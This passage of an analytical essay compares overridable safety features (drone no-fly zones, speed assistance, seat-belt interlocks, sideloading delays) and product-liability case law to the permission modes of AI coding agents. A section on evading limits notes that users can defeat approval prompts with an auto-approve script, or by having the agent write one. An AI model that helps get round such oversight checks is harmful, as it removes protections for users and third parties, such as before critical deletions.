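On January 9, 2025, a DJI drone punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting one of those fires, grounding the plane for about five days. The crash happened four days before DJI's new policy took effect, although DroneXL presents it as a test of that policy. The pilot's lawyers told NBC Los Angeles that he had relied on the no-fly feature and that it had failed. If so, the crash supports a version of Peltzman's argument, that trusting a limit can make people less careful in situations it misses.

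DJI now leaves deterrence largely to the law. A judge sentenced one drone pilot to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, according to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025). Such sentences deter other pilots only if the authorities can find them. Drones now broadcast an identifying signal, but these signals are too unreliable to be the only means of detection, according to Commercial UAV News. Victims of an AI agent may find it even harder to trace the person responsible, since nothing requires an agent to identify the person who runs it.

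Mill and Feinberg would find a drone no-fly zone much easier to justify than a helmet law, because it protects passengers and firefighters who never chose the risk. DJI gave up its no-fly zones for practical reasons, including that it was the only company bearing the burden. Some safety experts want the US government to require the zones from every manufacturer, which would keep reckless pilots from avoiding them by buying another brand.

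### A speed warning that comes back

Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and warns the driver or reduces power when the car exceeds it. The driver can press the accelerator to go faster or switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

Speeding endangers other people, so the case for a firm limit is strong in principle. But a car can misread a sign or miss a temporary limit, and braking hard on a motorway because of such a mistake would also be dangerous. An agent developer with an imperfect check for data leaks has a similar problem.

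In Europe, speed assistance turns back on for every trip, so a driver who doesn't want it has to switch it off each time. This reset is a useful model for permission modes. Claude Code, by contrast, saves a user's acceptance of bypass mode indefinitely. A reset makes the user's choice more recent but not necessarily more thoughtful, because a driver who switches off the assistance every morning may soon do so out of habit.

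### Android's one-day wait

Google is introducing identity checks for the developers of Android apps, including apps that people install from outside its store. Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reported in August that enforcement would start on September 30 in four countries. Users can still install apps from unverified developers, but the process is slower.

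According to 9to5Google, a user first turns on an option in the phone's developer settings and reads the warnings. The user then restarts the phone and goes through a one-time wait of 24 hours. After that, the user returns to the same page, confirms the choice, and can allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google explains that scammers rely on "manufactured urgency", so a day's delay gives their victims time to think. Programmers can avoid the wait by installing apps from a computer with a tool called ADB.

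The delay fits soft paternalism well, because someone with a scammer on the phone is under pressure and may not be choosing voluntarily. A hobbyist who still wants the app can install it the next day. But a scammer can call back the next day, and a user who allows unverified apps indefinitely won't face the delay again.

Developers have objected more than users have. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps, warned in 2025 that compulsory registration would end the project as it exists. The slower route addresses only part of this complaint. Few people will restart their phone and wait a day to try a small app they have just heard of, so its developer may lose most of the audience even though every user is still allowed to install it. Google also runs the main Android app store, so critics have the same reason to be suspicious as they do with Apple's disk-access controls.

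A similar wait for bypass mode would cost the freelance programmer $8 once, since she runs about four sessions each working day and saves $2 on each. If the developer withdrew the mode, she would lose $2,000 a year. If a disaster would cost her $100,000, she loses about $2,880 a year on average by using the mode, so the wait would recover its cost within a year if it led one such user in 360 to change her mind. If she had a deadline that day, she could use auto mode in the meantime.

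A wait only helps people who would choose differently on reflection. The programmer who thinks disasters are ten times rarer than they are will still think so tomorrow, unless the developer corrects her during the wait. It could show her the risk over a year of use, since cumulative figures seemed to persuade more people in Slovic's seat-belt experiment. A wait would also do little to protect her client's customers, because waiting doesn't make a user less likely to leak a database.

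### When users get around a limit

To disconnect an interlock, a driver had to find the right wire under the seat or dashboard. An approval prompt can be easier to defeat, because a user can write a short script that always answers yes, or ask the agent to write it. Users can also switch to a rival product, as DJI's customers could.

Suppose a strict limit prevents every disaster among users who leave it on, but 41% of users evade it, the same as the share of drivers without a belt in the first interlock study. If the users who evade it face average danger, the limit prevents 59% of disasters. A weaker check that prevents 70% of disasters and that nobody evades would do better. The strict limit would probably do even worse in practice, because the people who evade it may be the ones who take the most risks elsewhere.

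Users who evade a limit can also lose protections they would have kept. In bypass mode, Claude Code still asks before it deletes a home folder, but a script that approves every prompt would approve that one too. If the user moves to another product, the developer loses the records it would need to tell whether the limit helped.

Not every limit drives people away, however. About 95% of riders in Texas and Kentucky wore helmets while the law required them, though many plainly didn't want to. Police can see and stop a rider without a helmet, while nobody could see a disconnected interlock. Outsiders can't easily see an individual's permission mode either. But an employer can check the settings on its own machines, so a company may be able to enforce a limit on its staff better than a developer can enforce one on freelancers.

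Users also seem to resent some limits much more than others. The 1974 interlock kept cars from starting because of groceries on a seat, and DJI's zones held up pilots who already had permission to fly. GM's version delays a driver who won't buckle up by 20 seconds. A developer can learn which kind of limit it has built by measuring what share of the users it affects were doing something harmless.

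### What is different about agents

A developer would have to measure its agent's accident rate again with each major release, because the rate can change with the next model. Helmet studies stay useful for longer, and one from 2012 still applies, because the protection a helmet gives changes little from year to year.

The harm to users is also easier to reverse with agents. Seat belts and helmets prevent deaths and permanent brain injuries, while a backup can restore most of what an agent destroys on its user's own machine. American states still disagree about whether to require adult motorcyclists to wear helmets. The argument for letting riders choose is even stronger for a programmer risking her own files.

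Seat belts mainly protect the wearer, while no-fly zones mainly protect other people. Bypass mode can endanger the user, other people, or both, depending on what the agent can reach. For example, a setting that puts only a programmer's own work at risk may put half a million customers at risk once a client sends her a copy of its database.

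## What the law lets a buyer give up

An AI developer can usually withdraw a permission mode without breaking any law. Courts more often hear the opposite case, where a company let a buyer decline a safety feature and someone got hurt. Judges have to explain their rulings, so these cases contain a lot of careful reasoning about when a buyer's informed choice should relieve a company of responsibility.

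The rulings don't settle what a developer ought to do, because a court decides who pays for an injury, not whether the choice was right. Courts also disagree. New York lets knowledgeable buyers do without safety features that New Jersey may expect the manufacturer to build in, but a company's moral duties surely don't differ between the two states.

### A loader and a school bus

In December 1972, a logging business's loader left the road and hit a telephone pole, fatally injuring the driver. His employer had bought the machine without an optional frame that protects the driver in a rollover. In *Biss v. Tenneco, Inc* (1978), New York's Appellate Division upheld the dismissal of the suit against the manufacturer and the dealer. It reasoned that the danger of a rollover depends on the job and the site, which the buyer knows at least as well as the manufacturer, and that a buyer who knows about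 the option is responsible for choosing sensibly.

New York's highest court considered the question in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999). A school bus driver had reversed into a fellow driver, Concetta Scarangella. Their employer had declined an optional alarm that sounds whenever a bus reverses. The company's president had worked there for more than 30 years and knew about the alarm, but neighbours were already complaining about noise from the bus yard, so he told drivers to sound the horn instead. The court ruled for the manufacturer.

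In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* (2019), the court repeated its three conditions for excusing a manufacturer for selling a product without a safety feature. First, the buyer must know the product and its use thoroughly, and must actually know that the feature is available. Second, there must be normal uses in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature. Third, the buyer must be in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature in their planned use of the product.

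These conditions concern the quality of the decision, not its outcome. The manufacturer escaped liability even though Scarangella testified that she never heard a horn and the court acknowledged in *Fasolas* that her employer had failed to manage the risk.

The reasoning in *Biss* applies only partly to agents. A user knows what is on her machine, much as a logger knows his roads. But it is mainly the developer who can find out how often a model misreads an instruction.

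### Two users of bypass mode

American product liability law developed around physical injuries and damaged machinery, so a court might not apply it to lost files. The three conditions are still useful for deciding who should be responsible for the harm when a buyer declines a safeguard.

Suppose a professional runs bypass mode in a container that holds only a copy of a test project. She has read the documentation and knows that auto mode is available. Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated environments, so there are normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous. She knows exactly what she could lose and can throw the container away. All three conditions hold, so the developer would have a strong defence.

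Suppose a novice copies a command from a forum and starts bypass mode on the family computer to sort some photographs. The first condition probably fails. In a 2021 case from the New York courts, an employer's testimony that he "didn't know" a truck came with an optional backup alarm was enough to put that condition in doubt. The second condition still holds, because it concerns the product and not the person using it. The third probably fails, since the novice may not know what his relatives keep on the machine. The developer would lose this exemption but could still win the case, because a jury would weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer.

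Sometimes one person declines the safeguard and another uses the product. In *Fasolas*, a rental business bought a loader for about $22,000 without a door kit that cost $800 to $1,000. A customer died when a small tree slid into the open cab. The lower court had held that the exemption could never apply to a rental business, since its customers might be untrained. The highest court disagreed and ordered a new trial, because a business can control risk by choosing whom it rents to and for what work.

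Judge Rivera dissented because she thought the exemption made sense only if the person with the knowledge was the eventual user or controlled how that user operated the machine. Suppose a consultant sets up an agent in bypass mode for a small shop. The majority would ask whether the consultant understood the shop's needs, while Rivera would also ask what the shopkeeper understood. Her view is closer to the moral conditions of consent, which depend on what the consenting person understands.

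### Courts that expect more of the manufacturer

John Bexiga was 18 and working nights at a factory after school when his foreman put him on a punch press he had never used. After about 270 cycles, he reached back to straighten a metal disc just as his foot went to the pedal, and the press crushed his hand. A simple two-button control, which keeps both hands away from the press, would probably have prevented the injury.

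In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp* (1972), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a jury could find the press defective because it lacked a safety device. The court said that a manufacturer that can feasibly fit a necessary safety device may not leave the matter to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". It made an exception for devices that would make the machine unusable for its intended purposes. It also refused to let the manufacturer use Bexiga's carelessness as a defense, since the missing device was meant to guard against that kind of carelessness.

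*Finding middle ground* (Stuhan, 2010) treats the ruling as covering buyers who knowingly decline a safety device. But the manufacturer had not offered Bexiga's employer one, so the court never had to consider an informed refusal. According to FBT Gibbons' *When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay*, a 2026 survey for defence lawyers, courts in Minnesota and Alabama have gone further and applied the same principle to optional equipment. Michigan weighs risks and benefits case by case, while Iowa excuses the manufacturer only if the product has several uses and the safety feature would interfere with some of them.

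A user approving her 270th command of the day is in much the same position as Bexiga at the press. New Jersey's rule still would not justify compulsory approval prompts, because an agent that needs approval for every command can't be left to run overnight. An automated reviewer still allows overnight runs, so the rule gives a developer more reason to build one in. Iowa's version supports letting users turn off Claude Code's prompt before critical deletions, because that prompt interferes with unattended work in a disposable container.

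### Waivers that courts refuse to enforce

Declining a safety feature is different from giving up the right to sue. In 1955, Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. The small print limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed while Helen was driving, and the car hit a wall.

In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce the small print in a car warranty. Nearly all American carmakers used the same warranty, so a buyer who disliked it could not get better terms from another dealer. Users would have a similar complaint if every developer of a capable agent disclaimed responsibility in the same words.

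California's highest court considered a more explicit waiver in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). To enter a university hospital, Hugo Tunkl had to sign a form releasing it from liability for its staff's negligence. The court refused to enforce the release because it affected the public interest, and it listed the typical features of such waivers. The business is of a type suitable for public regulation. It offers a very important service, which some people need, to any member of the public who qualifies. It has much more bargaining power than its customers, and its standard contract doesn't let them pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence. The customer's person or property is under the business's control and exposed to its carelessness. A court can refuse to enforce a waiver that has only some of these features.

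A coding agent has several of the features that can make a liability waiver unenforceable in California. Developers offer agents to the public on standard terms, and an agent in bypass mode has a good deal of control over the user's property. Necessity is doubtful, because hardly anyone needs bypass mode the way a sick person needs a hospital, and California courts have generally enforced waivers for nonessential services such as gyms and ski slopes. A freelancer whose clients expect work at an agent's speed has a better argument for necessity than a hobbyist, though the availability of auto mode weakens it.

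*Tunkl* also suggests an alternative to both an override and a waiver. A developer could let users pay extra for a plan under which the developer remains responsible for disasters in bypass mode. Users could infer something about the danger from the price, and a developer that refused to sell such a plan at any price would reveal its own doubts about the mode.

In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), California's highest court held that even an otherwise enforceable waiver generally can't release claims for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. A warning dialog could therefore give little protection to a developer that knew for months that its agent wiped disks and did nothing to stop it.

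### People who never accepted the risk

A waiver is a contract, so it normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Helen Henningsen had signed nothing and could still sue. According to an account of product liability from the New Jersey courts, the ruling also protected other relatives and anyone else driving the car with the buyer's consent.

Bystanders have even less connection to the sale. In 2018, a dealership ordered a heavy truck without an optional system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if he doesn't react. The system's list price was $4,324, though a witness said the real charge was a little over $2,000. In 2020, the truck was going more than 55 miles an hour when it hit Lupe Ortiz's car at a red light, killing her and her passenger.

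A trial court dismissed her children's claims against the manufacturer, partly because an attentive driver would have stopped. In *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC* (2025), a California appeal court reversed, reasoning that drivers foreseeably fail to brake and that the manufacturer had designed the system for that situation. Bowman and Brooke's *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) stresses the limits of the ruling. The court held that manufacturers must take due care in deciding whether to install such systems, but not that they must always install them or that this truck was defective.

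The outcome was different in a federal case about a truck without similar systems that killed five people in stopped traffic (Tenth Circuit, 2023). The manufacturer argued that a heavy truck with working air brakes can be driven safely. According to IADC's *Driver Assistance Safety Technology*, the trial court agreed and the appeal court upheld its judgment. For bypass mode, the equivalent defence would be that the mode is safe if the user watches every command. A developer could hardly argue that, because people choose the mode so that they don't have to watch.

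*Ortiz* also discusses a worker who forgot to latch a chain across the entrance of a scissor lift and fell about 12 feet. The manufacturer had an alternative design with a self-closing gate, and the court let a jury decide whether the chain had caused the fall. An approval prompt is like the chain because it works only if the user acts correctly every time, while automated review is more like the gate. A developer that has measured how often people miss dangerous commands would find it hard to argue that such mistakes are unforeseeable.

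New York's rule is harder on third parties. Scarangella had no say in her employer's decision about the alarm, yet that decision relieved the manufacturer of liability. If a court applied the same rule to an agent's victims, they would have to sue the user, who often can't pay, as Shavell pointed out.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

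The directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person, including a user who accepted a warning dialog. The manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if someone else's conduct, such as a user's reckless choice of settings, contributed to the damage. But the victim's own fault can reduce or remove that liability.

A user's acceptance of bypass mode may therefore still count against her. A court could find that she was at fault for running the mode on a machine without backups. The court must also consider a product's labelling when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect, and the word "dangerously" in an option's name gives them little reason to expect it to be safe.

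The directive covers only some kinds of damage, and this matters a great deal for agents:

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a user's family photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a freelancer's client work | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Deletes a company's database | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| Publishes customers' addresses | Not the leak itself, because it destroys no data, though a resulting psychological illness could count |
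| Loses a user's savings in a bad trade | No, because lost money alone is not on the list |
| Disrupts a hospital system and injures a patient | Yes, even if the patient had never heard of the agent |

The directive excludes property only if people use it "exclusively" for professional purposes, so damage to a laptop used for both work and family life can be covered. The exclusion for data doesn't include the word "exclusively", so a file used for both is probably not covered. Most of the freelance programmer's own losses would probably not be covered either, nor would most of the harm from a leak of her client's database. Her client's customers would have to rely on data-protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

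Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. The exemption could cover some of the agents that are easiest to run without limits.

The rules on evidence may matter as much as the rules on damage. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records, and it presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to comply. A developer that never counted its disasters would benefit because it would have less to disclose. The directive partly corrects for this by also requiring a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, although the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

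### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a limit before any injury occurs. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely.

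The oversight duties for most of these systems now start on 2 December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties by 16 months without changing them. For systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, they start in August 2028.

An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but an agent that ranks job applicants falls within it. The article requires oversight suited to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Long unattended runs might therefore be lawful if somebody competent can monitor and stop them. An employer couldn't have the provider leave out the means of oversight, because the article also protects the applicants' fundamental rights. This override protects third parties and is much narrower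 than a ban on autonomous operation.

### Responsibility for an agent the user configured

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. If an agent defames a stranger, neither its operator nor its developer can use that defense. Both can still dispute causation and how much each was at fault, so the statute doesn't decide what share of the fault a user takes on by choosing bypass mode.

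Contracts settle some of what the law leaves open. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. The Product Liability Directive doesn't prevent this, since it doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA also notes that under the directive, a company that sells another developer's agent under its own brand is liable as if it had made the agent itself.

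The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help victims sue the people and companies at fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still split in October over whether to bring such rules back. For now, whether a European user must pay for the harm her settings cause depends largely on national law.

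### Justified limits and defensive ones

Liability can lead a developer to adopt some limits that help people and others that mainly keep it out of court. The National Association of Manufacturers (2025) warned California's highest court that the *Ortiz* ruling could push companies to sell only fully equipped models, which many buyers couldn't afford, or to stop inventing safety features. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that maximising safety in one area can reduce it in another. Both groups supported the manufacturer, and the *Ortiz* court had already answered part of the objection by requiring due care rather than every available device.

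Their worry is still reasonable. Suppose a user runs bypass mode in a sealed virtual machine and saves $2,000 worth of time a year. Offering her the mode earns the developer an extra $30 a year, but its lawyers estimate that possible claims would cost $50 a year. If the developer withdraws the mode, it gains $20 and she loses $1,970. The developer has no reason to count her loss beyond the $30 she would have paid.

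Medicine offers some evidence that people respond to liability in this way. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that reduced doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, so some of the extra care had apparently done little for them. But doctors' incentives differ from a software company's, because insurers often pay for unnecessary tests, while a developer that annoys its users may lose them.

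A limit can also be justified even if the developer adopts it only out of fear of liability. When the freelance programmer has a customer database on her laptop, bypass mode harms other people more on average than it benefits her, so a developer would be right to block leaks even if it only wanted to avoid paying for them. Liability works worst where the law leaves out large harms, as the European directive leaves out most leaks, or where the developer can't tell exposed users from isolated ones. Lawsuits also usually come after the damage, whereas Tesla withdrew its rolling-stop setting after meeting a regulator and before any known crash.

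Unclear rules probably also encourage developers to set limits to protect themselves from liability. In 2009, New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that a manufacturer had not met the *Scarangella* conditions in a case about a loading-dock safety device that a buyer had declined. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Is there anything optional about safety?*, the dissenters complained that manufacturers no longer had a roadmap for selling optional devices. A developer facing similar uncertainty may find it easier to withdraw a mode than to predict how a jury will judge its warning.

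When the conditions are clear, a developer has a reason to inform its users, because it escapes liability only if they understand what they are declining. *In Compliance Magazine* advises manufacturers to check this by surveying a random sample of buyers. A developer could ask 500 people who had just enabled bypass mode what the agent can reach and which safer modes are available. If most of them couldn't answer, the developer would know that its dialog neither protected users nor shielded it from liability.
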